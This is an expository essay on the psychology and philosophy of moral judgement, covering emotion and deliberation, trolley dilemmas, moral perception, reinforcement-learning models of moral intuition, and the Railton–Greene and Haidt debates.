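# Emotion and deliberation in human moral judgement, and what a machine moral reasoner would need

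## What moral judgement is and how it is studied

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, a person or a state of affairs is right, wrong, good, bad, permitted or required. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these verdicts come from feeling or from reason. Psychologists began to study the question in the twentieth century, first by asking children about stories of theft and punishment, and later by timing adults' answers and scanning their brains.

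An ordinary case includes most of the elements of moral judgement. In a team meeting, a man presents an analysis that his colleague wrote and lets the manager thank him for it. The colleague feels her face go hot. Almost at once she thinks that what he did was wrong, though she might need a moment to explain why. On the train home she thinks it over more slowly. She considers that the manager may have asked him to speak for the whole team, or that he may have meant to name her and lost his thread. But she also remembers that he did the same thing to someone else in the spring. By the time she gets off, she may have kept, softened or dropped her judgement.

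### Affect, intuition and deliberation

Her hot face is a sign of affect, a feeling that marks something as good or bad. Affect ranges from faint unease to a full emotion such as anger or guilt. Her immediate verdict is an intuition, a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the steps that led to it. Her thinking on the train is deliberation, which is slow, conscious reasoning by weighing reasons, applying principles or comparing cases.

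Not all psychologists define intuition this way. Jonathan Haidt, who holds that intuitions drive most moral judgement, makes a good-or-bad feeling part of the definition. Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2008), in *The psychology of moral reasoning*, leave feeling out and define an intuition as an inference from unconscious premises to a conscious conclusion. Someone who hears a few bars of piano music and thinks "Debussy" has had an intuition in this sense, whether or not a good or bad feeling came with it. The second definition is the safer starting point, because if intuitions involve feeling by definition, no experiment could find a moral intuition without it.

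"Fast" and "emotional" are therefore different properties. Most people can instantly judge that it is wrong to take a paper clip from the office, without feeling much about it. Emotions can also be slow. Jealousy requires some conscious understanding of its cause, and the woman on the train may well be angrier after twenty minutes' thought than she was in the meeting.

Bucciarelli and colleagues tested whether emotional reactions and moral judgements are separable. They gave 47 students in Turin forty one-sentence stories, half about good deeds and half about bad ones, and asked whether their emotional reaction or their moral judgement came first. A clear majority reported the emotion first for 19 of the stories and the judgement first for 8. For a story about two friends in different countries who always met for each other's birthdays, 46 of the 47 students reported the emotion first. For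 one about a woman who lied to send an innocent person to prison, 41 reported the judgement first. Because people are often wrong about the order of their own thoughts and feelings, the researchers then timed another 54 students. These students were quicker to say how a story made them feel than whether it was right or wrong when it involved kindness or graphic violence, but slower when it involved perjury or bribery. Answers took nine or ten seconds on average, including reading time, so the method cannot detect a reaction as it begins. Still, the results count against any theory in which emotion always comes before moral judgement or always comes after it.

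Deliberation is slower than intuition, and only deliberation lets people hold an intermediate conclusion in working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once, and reason from it. Suppose that everyone is prejudiced against prejudiced people, and that Anne is prejudiced against Beth. Is Chuck prejudiced against Di? The intuitive answer is no, because the premises do not mention Chuck or Di. The correct answer is yes, but people reach it only by deliberating. Anne is prejudiced, so everyone is prejudiced against her, including Di. That makes Di prejudiced, so everyone is prejudiced against Di, including Chuck.

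It is harder to establish whether people use this ability before they reach a moral verdict or only afterwards to defend one. Bucciarelli and colleagues asked ten people to think aloud while deciding which of two characters deserved more blame or praise. In one story, a shopkeeper sold guns without checking anyone's record, and a customer went home and shot his wife. In 35% of the recordings the speaker reasoned step by step to a verdict, and in 15% the verdict came immediately. The other half began with a verdict followed directly by "because", which fits either account. The sample was very small, and understanding the stories itself required some inference. Even so, a speaker who argued back and forth about the shopkeeper's responsibility had probably not reached a verdict beforehand.

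### Hume and Kant

David Hume (1711–1776) held that reason alone cannot produce moral approval or disapproval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, reason in Hume's account establishes what a motive or character trait is likely to lead to. We can therefore learn through reason that a trait does harm, but counting it a vice also requires a sentiment of disapproval. The woman in the meeting may resent her colleague simply because she lost out from what he did. For Hume, her disapproval becomes moral only when she considers his conduct from a "general point of view", as a spectator would who had no stake in the affair but could sympathise with everyone in it.

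Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that moral requirements are requirements of reason. He thought a person deciding what to do should state the principle she would be acting on and ask whether she could will it as a law for everyone. The man in the meeting would have to will that people claim others' work whenever it benefits them, and a manager's thanks would then lose their value. Kant objected to basing morality on feeling because feeling varies. If duty rested on feeling, it would bind tender-hearted people more tightly than others, whereas he took the moral law to hold for every rational being.

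The two philosophers were to some extent answering different questions. How people judge is a matter for observation and experiment, but how they ought to judge is not, or at least not only. Kant insisted that an empirical approach can show how people act but never how they ought to act. In his notes he granted that theories of moral feeling explain rather well how people judge, but denied that they could justify those judgements. So a psychologist who discovered that anger lies behind most condemnations of credit-taking would not have refuted Kant, and a philosopher with a sound argument that credit-taking is wrong would have learned nothing from it about what went on in the woman's head. Findings about how a verdict arises can bear on whether to trust it, for instance by exposing an unreliable process, but drawing that conclusion requires a further argument.

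### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the modern evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, test cases in which harming one person would save several others. Philosophers devised them to find the principles behind firm moral opinions. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working to a track where one man is. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both could save five people at the expense of one, but most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled by the judge's plan.

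The pair of cases that psychologists now use most comes from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large man. Pushing him in front of the trolley would kill him, but his body would stop it before it reached the five.

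Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one man in the switch case, 51% in the footbridge case and 72% in a third version, the loop. In the loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the one man's body did not stop it. The three cases ranked in the same order in all 42 countries.

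That order is about as well established as any result in moral psychology, but the percentages are much less certain. The participants were volunteers, and roughly a third of them were young, college-educated men. Thomson wrote in 1985 that everybody she had asked rejected the shove. In an earlier experiment that Bucciarelli and colleagues describe, 90% approved of the switch and 10% of the shove. Acceptance of the shove seems to have risen over recent decades. The questions also differ. Thomson asked whether the act would be permissible, while the question on the website was what the man at the scene should do.

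Awad and colleagues name two differences that might explain why the shove seems worse when the numbers are identical. In the switch case, the one death is a side effect, and the rescue would go just as well if the man were not there, while on the footbridge his death is the means of rescue. The footbridge case also requires the bystander to use force on someone with his own hands. In the loop case, the man's body is necessary for the rescue, but the bystander uses no such force. Approval falls by 9 points from the switch to the loop and by 21 from the loop to the footbridge. That suggests that force matters more to people than the philosophers' distinction between means and side effect, though the cases differ in other ways too. Thomson looked to rights, arguing that toppling a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley infringes nobody's.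 The psychologist Joshua Greene proposes instead that the shove sets off an automatic emotional reaction, which controlled reasoning can overrule.

Researchers call approval of the harm a utilitarian response and rejection of it a deontological response, after two kinds of moral theory. Under utilitarianism, people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, giving everyone's welfare equal weight. Deontological theories include duties, such as a duty not to kill, that a better outcome does not automatically override. But a person can give either response without accepting anything like the theory it is named after.

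Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, describes how this might happen. A person considering the shove recognises a duty to save lives and a duty not to harm the innocent, feels the pull of both, and decides that saving lives matters more in this case. Weighing duties against each other is standard deontological thinking, whereas a strict utilitarian has only one duty and so nothing to weigh it against. Kahane cites findings that people who approve of such harm tend to feel guilty about it, and that people allowed to rate both options often call both somewhat wrong. Neither finding is what one would expect if people had simply added up the lives.

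Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Utilitarians are supposed to be impartial, but *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites studies in which people's willingness to sacrifice one person to save several depended heavily on whether the people involved were compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* summarises experiments in which people who approved of sacrifice were no more willing than others to give money to people in need in poor countries, and scored lower on some measures of impartial concern.

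The labels also blur the difference between what an answer recommends and how odd it feels. In the footbridge case, the utilitarian answer goes against most people's intuitions. But when the choice is whether to lie to a murderer to protect his victim, most people find the utilitarian answer (lie) obvious and Kant's refusal strange. The two terms are best read only as convenient names for two answers.

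### Moral rules and conventional rules

Killing a man to stop a trolley is clearly a moral matter, but it is often less clear whether an everyday rule is a moral one. In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began to study whether children treat all rules alike. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg and, before him, Jean Piaget believed that young children do. Turiel described a small offence to children, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asked whether it was wrong. He then asked why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school or in another country.

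Over the following decade, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the answers fell overwhelmingly into two groups. Children said hitting was wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it hurts. They said wearing pyjamas was wrong only where a rule forbade it, and their reasons concerned rules, custom or getting into trouble. Most children made the distinction by their fourth birthday. Turiel concluded that people treat rules about harm, justice and rights as moral, and rules that merely coordinate behaviour as conventional.

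The main doubt is whether this division holds outside the schoolyard, where most of the early examples came from. Later researchers who asked about slavery, whipping and rape found that the answers clustered less neatly, although critics dispute their methods. People also give the "moral" answers about some offences that cause no obvious harm. Hindu participants in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar considered it a serious moral wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these participants did see harm in it, because they believed that fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite and that this might lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. That reply is fair in the widow's case, but it works less well against a 1991 result from Turiel's own group. Many American students in that study judged incest wrong everywhere and whatever the law said, and they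 typically justified this by appeal to custom or to what is natural, without mentioning harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as unsettled. It also warns that some writers in this field mistakenly assume that showing a judgement is moral, rather than about manners or law, shows that it is correct.

Taking credit for a colleague's work is hard to classify under Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules. Whose name belongs on a slide is largely a matter of convention, which may differ between a law firm and a laboratory. But once there is a convention, someone who ignores it takes something from another person. A newcomer who did not know how the office assigns credit could watch the whole meeting and see nothing wrong. Bucciarelli and colleagues give a similar example, in which whether a student who brings notes into an examination is cheating depends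 entirely on the rules of that examination, but cheating is still a moral matter.

Three questions remain. What do feeling and deliberation each contribute to a moral judgement? Are people's conflicting answers to cases that look alike a reason to distrust those answers? And what would a machine need to reason morally, given how much even a dispute over a slide depends on knowing how people ordinarily behave?

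## How emotion directs attention to what matters morally, and how it is trained

The woman in the meeting could judge her colleague only because she noticed what he had done. Someone else at the table, who also knew whose analysis it was, might have been distracted and missed it. He might share her views about taking credit, but nothing would have prompted him to apply them. Several philosophers think that emotion is often what makes people notice. In their view, anger, fear or sympathy works somewhat like perception, alerting a person to an insult, a danger or someone's distress before they apply any principle to the case.

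### Noticing before judging

The standard example comes from the philosopher Lawrence Blum's 1991 article *Moral Perception and Particularity*. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train with no free seats, and a woman with two full shopping bags is standing near them. John sees her, and could say afterwards that she was there, but he does not notice her discomfort. Joan notices it straight away. Even if both believe that people should give up their seats to those who need them more, only Joan sees an occasion to act on that belief. Blum counts John's lapse as a moral shortcoming, and a worse one if he regularly misses such things than if he is distracted that day.

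The example does not show that Joan felt anything. A train guard with twenty years' experience might notice the woman out of habit, without emotion. In another of Blum's examples, emotion gets in the way of noticing. Tim, who is white, is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her child. A taxi passes them and stops for him, and he is so relieved that he gets in without registering what the driver has done. It occurs to him only later that the driver may have passed them over because of their race.

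Iris Murdoch was interested in how people correct this kind of blindness. In *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in her 1970 book *The Sovereignty of Good*, she describes a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. The woman finds her daughter-in-law noisy and undignified, though she treats her impeccably. In time she begins to suspect that she is being snobbish and jealous, makes herself look again, and comes to think the younger woman spontaneous rather than undignified. The mother-in-law's behaviour has not changed, but Murdoch thinks she has achieved something morally important, because people can choose only within the world they see. Murdoch calls the achievement attention, a term she took from Simone Weil, and means by it a patient, just and loving way of looking at someone. Jealousy had distorted the mother-in-law's view, and something like love improved it. Murdoch therefore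 does not think people should trust every emotion, since some distort what they see, and it can take long effort to replace these with emotions that help them see accurately.

Christine Tappolet takes the comparison with perception more literally. In *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), she argues that emotions are perceptual experiences of value. Fear presents a dog as dangerous roughly as sight presents it as brown. People do not choose either kind of experience, and both kinds can be correct or mistaken. Both can also persist when people know better. Someone who knows that a spider is harmless may still fear it, just as two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Tappolet concludes that a person with no reason to distrust an emotion is entitled to believe what it presents, as people ordinarily believe their eyes.

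Sabine Roeser ties emotion more closely to judgement in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011), where she holds that a moral emotion is both a feeling and an evaluative judgement, and that moral intuitions are typically such emotions. This makes fear of a harmless spider harder to describe, since the frightened person seems to judge the spider both dangerous and harmless. But it also gives emotion a larger role in argument. Roeser, who has written a good deal about technological risk, thinks the indignation of people living beside a hazardous site can point to an unfair division of burdens that a calculation of expected deaths leaves out.

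One can accept Blum's observation without supposing that people perceive values. In *Attunement and Reason*, Wu argues that many claims about moral perception are better understood as claims about attention, and defines attunement as a readiness to attend to a particular target. On this view, John and Joan may see the same carriage but be ready to attend to different parts of it. An emotional disposition such as sympathy could be one source of that readiness.

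### Whether an emotion is a reason

Michael Brady accepts that emotions direct attention but denies that they justify beliefs as perceptions do. In *Emotional Insight* (2013), he points out that frightened people usually look for evidence beyond the fear itself. Someone who wakes to a noise downstairs keeps listening because the fear holds their attention on the noise and makes them search for signs of an intruder. Whatever they then notice, such as a footstep or the cat, is their reason for believing or disbelieving that there is danger. At best, the fear served as a substitute for that reason until they found it. By contrast, seeing a cup on the table is normally reason enough to believe it is there. A hot face is a poor reason for believing it was wrong to take credit for an analysis, and a better one is that someone else did the work.

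Defenders of the perceptual theory reply that people also double-check what they see when the light is bad or a mistake would be serious. Someone who looks twice at a shape in the fog still got some evidence from the first look. Likewise, the search for reasons that follows an emotion may add to a reason the person already had. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient has some reason to call a doctor even before she can say what is wrong.

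The nurse's case is persuasive mostly because she has seen many patients and later found out which of them got worse. A first-day student with the same feeling would have a much weaker reason. So the reply works best for emotions that have proved accurate in the past, and the disagreement with Brady leads to the question of how emotions become accurate. Brady and the perceptual theorists agree on the narrower point that emotion can direct people's attention to the right things.

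### Do moral words stand out?

In *The Moral Pop-Out Effect* (2014), Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel tested whether morality affects awareness. They flashed strings of letters on a screen, covered each with a mask, and asked people whether the string was a word. Some of the words were moral, such as "kill" and "should", and others were not, such as "die" and "could". People recognised the moral words more often, but only when the exposure was close to the threshold of awareness. With less time they could make out neither kind, and with more time they read both easily.

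Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl proposed a more ordinary explanation in *Enhanced Visual Awareness for Morality and Pajamas?* (2015). The moral words were related in meaning, unlike the comparison words, and reading one word makes related words easier to retrieve from memory, an effect called semantic priming. Firestone and Scholl therefore repeated the experiment with words about clothing, and again with words about transport, and found the same advantage. Few people would expect human vision to be especially sensitive to clothing, so the advantage probably arose in memory rather than in sight. Gantman and Van Bavel replied that the advantage in their own data did not depend on whether the preceding word was moral. That counts against priming from one word to the next, though a list full of related words could also create an expectation over the whole session.

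Even if Gantman and Van Bavel are right, their result gives little support to the theory that *emotion* directs moral attention, because they found that differences in how arousing or unpleasant the words were did not explain the effect. Recognising the word "kill" on a screen is also very different from noticing that a stranger's bags are heavy.

Neuroscientists once treated the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, as the seat of fear, and Greene took its activity during moral dilemmas as a sign of emotion. *Controlled and Automatic Processes in Moral Decision-Making* (Raia, 2025) reviews evidence that the amygdala responds to threats because they demand attention, and that it helps assign value to many kinds of stimuli. If so, attending to something and feeling its importance may be hard to separate in the brain, and amygdala activity alone would not show that an emotion, rather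 than a shift of attention, produced a verdict.

### Learning that pushing people is bad

If emotional attention resembles the nurse's unease, people should be able to train it. Wright defends the importance of moral perception by comparing it with expertise, citing research on how much skilled performers depend on refined perception. The comparison leaves open what training changes. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett, in *Models of morality* (2013), independently took an answer from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and programs learn from reward and punishment. A "model-free" learner stores a value for each act, built up from past rewards and punishments. A "model-based" learner works out what an act will lead to and values the act by those outcomes.

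The first method needs only one line of arithmetic:

V(a) ← V(a) + α[r − V(a)]

V(a) is the stored, or cached, value of act *a*, and *r* is the reward that has just followed the act, which is negative for a punishment. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the gap between the actual and expected reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the stored value. In Cushman's illustration, an act with a stored value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and the value rises to 1.5, which closes a little under a third of the gap.

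Suppose a child pushes other children. Let the stored value of pushing someone start at 0 and let α be 0.2. Each push ends with tears and a scolding, which together count as −10. After the first push the value is 0 + 0.2(−10 − 0) = −2. After the second it is −2 + 0.2(−10 + 2) = −3.6, after the third about −4.9, and after the tenth about −8.9. By then pushing people feels bad to the child, even if the child doesn't remember any of the ten occasions or expect any particular result.

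The second method uses a different sum:

Q(a) = Σ p(o|a)u(o)

Here p(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the person does *a*, and u(o) is how good or bad that outcome is. The learner multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds up the results. On the playground this leads to much the same choice as the stored value, since a push will almost certainly bring −10 and not pushing brings 0.

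The two methods give different answers in the footbridge case. Let each death count as −100. In the story, the large man's body is certain to stop the trolley, so Q(push) = 1 × (−100) = −100, while Q(stand still) = 1 × (−500) = −500. Pushing is therefore much better when judged by outcomes. But it is worse when judged by stored values, because the stored value of pushing someone is still −8.9 and that of standing still is about 0. The stored values don't reflect the danger to the five workmen, because nothing in the formula refers to what will happen this time. The switch case has no such conflict. Few people have a history of being punished for throwing switches, so the stored value of throwing one is near 0 and the choice depends on the outcomes.

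The calculation by outcomes also depends on believing that the man's body would stop the trolley. Suppose it has a probability *p* of doing so, and that otherwise all six die. Then Q(push) = −100p − 600(1 − p), which is greater than −500 only if *p* is greater than 0.2. Someone who doubts that a man could stop a trolley might therefore reject the push on outcomes alone.

Cushman insists that both methods involve affect and both involve processing information, so the two formulas are not emotion and reason under new names. Knowing that five is more than one moves nobody to act unless deaths matter to them, and a person must recognise an act as pushing someone before its stored value can have any effect. The methods differ in whether the value attaches to the act or to its outcome. This is one of Cushman's reasons for revising dual-process theory, which in Greene's original version contrasted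 automatic emotion with controlled reasoning.

### Evidence for stored values

The clearest demonstration of stored value comes from rats. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it away from the lever until it loses interest in eating, and then put it back. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing although it no longer wants the food, and under others it stops, as one would expect if it were thinking of the food. Rats seem able to act either on stored value or by thinking about the outcome, and there is good evidence that people can too.

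Stored value can also spread backwards from a reward to whatever comes before it. In macaque experiments that Cushman describes, certain midbrain cells fired when the animals received juice. Once a visual signal reliably came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead. If social signals acquire value in the same way, a tightening face or a raised hand would come to feel alarming before any blow lands. That would give the perceptual theorists a mechanism for at least some of the cases they describe.

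The most direct evidence about moral feeling comes from pretend harm. Cushman and his co-workers asked people to hit a man's "leg" with a hammer when they knew the leg was a plastic pipe inside his trousers, or to fire a heavy replica gun at the experimenter's face. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a bodily sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made a similar movement that looked harmless. They expected no injury, so fear of causing one cannot explain the reaction. In a further study, people who said it would upset them to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrificial harm, even when the two sets of questions were asked two years apart. How much it upset them to see a footballer break a leg predicted their answers weakly or not at all.

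Most of those participants had presumably never shot anyone. Cushman and Crockett both reply that people can acquire stored values by watching others and by listening to warnings. Crockett adds that imagined consequences may also train these values, so that when a person pictures the result of an act, the stored value shifts a little, as if the result had happened.

The theory must also explain why harm seems worse as a means than as a side effect, even when nobody pushes anyone. Cushman suggests that stored values attach to steps in a plan. Using the man's body to stop a trolley requires the step "harm this person", which has gone badly in the past, while turning a trolley requires only "divert the threat". Crockett's explanation is that people tend to stop following a chain of events when it reaches something horrible. They can ignore a death that is a side effect and still count the rescue,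 but when the rescue depends on the death, ignoring the death means ignoring the rescue too.

Crockett's account adds a third influence, a reflex-like tendency to hold back when something bad is expected. The choice depends on the sum of all three. To take invented numbers, suppose that the outcomes contribute +4 in favour of pushing, the stored value −5 and the reflex −1. The total is −2, and the standard formula for turning such totals into probabilities, 1/(1 + e²), gives about a 12% chance of choosing to push. For the switch, without the −5, the total is +3 and the chance is about 95%. The account can therefore produce very different choices in the two cases. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a suitable choice of weights will fit almost any percentage until someone measures the three contributions separately.

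Ayars (2016) raises more specific difficulties. Many acts, such as touching a hot stove, come to feel bad through experience without coming to seem immoral, so moral judgement must require something more. The account also predicts that, other things being equal, people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge differently, but Ayars found very little evidence of this. Finally, to explain why intention matters, the account needs assumptions that lack independent support, such as Cushman's about steps in a plan.

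### Railton's defence of trained feeling

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks affect is usually much more sophisticated than a stored value. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he describes the affective system as one that learns flexibly and keeps revising its evaluation of what is good and bad in a situation, and he rejects the picture of moral intuitions as quick, push-button responses. One of his examples is a defence lawyer whose case is strong on paper but who feels, without at first knowing why, that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks to the jurors from conviction, and wins. Her feeling went against her habits and drew on years of dealing with people.

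Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, adds evidence that even rats do more than repeat rewarded actions. As a rat nears a fork in a familiar maze, activity in its mental map represents each path ahead in turn. When the rat rests, the activity traces routes it has never taken, including short cuts. Railton infers that much of what feels like immediate intuition comes from rapid simulation of this kind, using unconscious models of people and situations.

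To test the idea, Railton polled his ethics students on some new trolley cases. In Beckon, a bystander waves encouragingly to a large man across the track, who steps forward and stops the trolley with his body. In Wave, a similar gesture gets five workers off the track but leads a sixth person to step onto it. In Bus, a passenger who is getting off can shove a large man into a suicide bomber, which kills both of them but saves five people on board. He also asked whether the students would trust a friend more or less after learning that the friend had done one of these things.

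| Case | Should do it | Would trust the friend less | Would trust the friend more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 18% | 26% |
| Wave | 87% | 13% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 78% | 0% |
| Beckon | 42% | 79% | 0% |
| Bus | 70% | 20% | 41% |

These were shows of opinion in classes of roughly 30 to 45, not controlled experiments, as Railton acknowledges. Still, they are hard for a simple version of the stored-value account to explain. Most students approved of the violent shove in Bus, but most rejected the friendly gesture in Beckon, which is almost the same as the one in Wave. Railton attributes this to people modelling the agent as well as the act. Luring a trusting man to his death takes a coldness that waving at five people in danger does not. Several studies he cites found that people who endorse the footbridge push tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy. The students' loss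 of trust may therefore have been reasonable, even among those who thought pushing was right.

Railton also argues that if a stored value caused the feeling that pushing is worse in the footbridge case, the feeling should have faded by now. Someone who always flips the light switch on the way down to the cellar will flip it even when going to replace the dead bulb, but the habit fades after a few weeks in the dark. Philosophers have thought about the footbridge for decades and still feel that pushing is worse. He contrasts this with one class's answers to a question about self-driving cars, which did change. At first, only 38% of the students wanted such a car to hit a wall and kill its rider to spare five pedestrians. After they learned that most of them had been picturing themselves inside the car, 57% did, and a week later 63% did.

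The cellar comparison is weaker than it looks, because a dead bulb gives feedback every evening, whereas nobody has pushed a man off a bridge and seen five workmen saved as a result. Daily life keeps confirming that pushing people ends badly. By the formula above, a stored value should not change without new rewards. Its persistence is a puzzle only if imagined consequences can retrain it, as Crockett proposes, and if philosophers have imagined the rescue vividly enough for that to happen.

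### Greene's reply

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, grants most of what Railton says about learning but objects that even a sophisticated learner needs good data and good training to form good intuitions. Good data are past cases representative of those in which the person will use the intuitions, and good training is feedback in line with what the person really values. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean, for example, may manage in the Mediterranean but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba.

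Greene also distinguishes how flexibly a feeling forms from how flexible it is in use. A feeling can form from a wide range of experience and still be rigid when it arises. People can overrule their horror at pushing the man, for example, but they cannot make it go away.

The title comes from a fable about the rat that no longer wants food. One rat keeps pressing the lever and claims that duty requires it. Another thinks that a rat of good character would press. A third feels the same urge to press, notices that the food is piling up uneaten, and stops. Greene thinks that philosophers who reject utilitarianism because of the footbridge case resemble the first two rats. The case stipulates that an act that nearly always does harm will do the most good this time. A feeling trained in the ordinary world has not been shaped by situations like that, so it is poor evidence about them.

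In everyday life, by contrast, people get constant feedback on lying, stealing and hitting within their own group, and Greene expects their intuitions about these to be fairly good. He would include the lawyer's feel for her jury. But he points out that a prosecutor with an even better feel for the jurors could play on their prejudices to get an innocent man convicted. A courtroom gives lawyers feedback on what persuades, and a community can likewise reward its members for sharing its hostilities. This is what he means by bad training, and more experience of the same kind would make the resulting intuitions worse.

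Railton accepts that biased or unrepresentative experience produces biased intuitions, and he names racism as an example. He also gives an example of feeling correcting itself, in which many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage after friends and relatives came out to them. Greene agrees, but notes that the conditions were unusual. Gay children are born into families that disapprove of homosexuality, so those families got feedback they would never have sought. White parents with strong racial prejudices don't get feedback in this way, because they do not unexpectedly have a black child.

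Greene concedes that some intuitions may come from unconscious models rather than stored values, as a fluent speaker's sense of grammar perhaps does. He doubts that this would help much, because people cannot adjust an unconscious model at will. If the rules of English changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, similarly concludes that philosophers who rely on an intuition must still give some reason to think it trustworthy, however impressive the learning behind it.

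Greene has the stronger argument on this general point, and Railton hardly disputes it. It is still unclear how far trained feeling can generalise beyond the cases that trained it. If it consists of stored values, it should fail soon after the link between act and outcome changes, but if it draws on a rich model of people, it might cope with situations that nobody has met before, just as the rat's map includes short cuts the rat has never run.

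### Evidence that would separate them

Greene suggests that the shove in Bus may trigger the same recoil as on the footbridge, but that people easily override it because of the bomber. Railton's account suggests that the recoil itself should be weaker, since the simulation includes the whole situation from the start. His polls can't distinguish these explanations because they recorded verdicts, and both explanations predict the same verdict. Measuring the constriction of blood vessels while people act out the two shoves, as in the pretend-harm study, could distinguish them.

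Cushman proposed another test, which compares pushing someone with the hands, a typical way to do harm, with pushing someone with the buttocks, an unusual one. An experimenter could match the two for force, contact, intention and result. If people judged pushing with the hands to be worse, that would be evidence for stored values, because both shoves need the same callousness, so a model of the agent gives little reason to distinguish them.

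Training studies would bear on the dispute more directly. People could play a realistic game in which shoving a character reliably saves others. If their aversion disappears as soon as this rule is explained, it depends on a model, but if it shrinks only over many rounds, it is a stored value. Comparing people who have learned different things about physical force, such as judo teachers and librarians, would address the gap Ayars identified, though the two groups probably differed before they chose their occupations.

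None of these experiments would show whether a feeling is right in an unfamiliar case. To test that, researchers would need questions with answers they can check, such as whether a remark will hurt someone or whether a stranger will keep a promise. They could then measure how quickly accuracy drops as the people and settings become less familiar. The footbridge case has no agreed answer, so people could still disagree about whether to push even if they had a complete account of how the feeling arose.

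## Whether emotion produces moral verdicts

Emotion might help people notice what matters but play no further part in what they conclude. Four different claims link emotion to the moral verdict itself, and the woman in the meeting illustrates each. Her anger may have caused her verdict, so that she would have seen nothing to object to if she had stayed calm. Or it may have amplified a verdict she would have reached anyway, making it harsher. Or the anger may have followed from the verdict, because she had already judged, perhaps unconsciously, that he was taking something of hers. The most ambitious claim is that nobody could have moral concepts without emotion. On this view, she might judge a stranger's case coldly today, but only because she first learned what "wrong" means through anger, guilt and sympathy.

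An emotion can follow from one verdict and amplify the next, so more than one of these claims may be true. Testing them requires different evidence. Experimenters can test whether emotion causes or amplifies verdicts by changing how people feel while keeping the facts of a case the same. Studies of adults who lost some of their emotions after a brain injury can show whether verdicts still depend on those emotions. But these adults learned right from wrong before the injury, so only studies of people whose emotions have been weak since childhood can show whether moral concepts require emotion.

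### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason about them afterwards, mostly when someone asks them to explain. This is the social intuitionist model. It has six links:

1. Intuitive judgement. The woman sees her colleague accept the manager's thanks, and the verdict that he is doing wrong comes to her without effort.
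2. Post hoc reasoning. She looks for arguments to support the verdict she already holds.
3. Reasoned persuasion. She puts those arguments to a friend at work. Haidt thinks that such arguments seldom persuade anyone, and that when they do, it is by setting off a new intuition and not by their logic. The friend might picture his own analysis on the screen, for instance, and feel indignant.
4. Social persuasion. The friend may also condemn the man simply because she does, before he has heard any argument.
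5. Reasoned judgement. Occasionally a person reasons to a verdict that contradicts the intuition. Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. A strong intuition tends to persist underneath the new verdict.
6. Private reflection. By looking at the case from another side, a person may set off a competing intuition. If the woman on the train imagines losing her own thread in front of a manager, she may feel some sympathy for the man. She then follows the stronger intuition or uses a principle to choose between them.

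Haidt expects reasoned judgement and private reflection to be rare, except perhaps among philosophers. Reasoning still has plenty of influence in the model, but mostly on other people. Two friends discussing the meeting would each offer reasons that trigger intuitions in the other, and they would probably converge if one of them started without a strong view. Two people who start with strong opposing intuitions, as in many arguments about abortion, may end up further apart, because each spends the conversation thinking of defences. Haidt is describing how people judge; he does not claim that they ought to trust their intuitions, and he cites evidence that doing so often leads to bad public policy.

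Haidt also warns that intuition and reasoning do not correspond to emotion and cognition, since he counts intuition as a kind of cognition. But his definition of a moral intuition includes affect, and he says that intuitions, "including moral emotions", directly cause moral judgements. His model therefore includes two claims, that reasoning comes late and that affect is present when the verdict forms, and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

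Even the claim about reasoning rests partly on studies of non-moral judgements. Psychologists have often found people reasoning towards a conclusion they wanted, but according to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a 2015 review, most of those conclusions were about the person reasoning, such as how clever or healthy they were. Moral verdicts often concern strangers. The review also finds, however, that people who see an issue in moral terms reason about it in a biased way.

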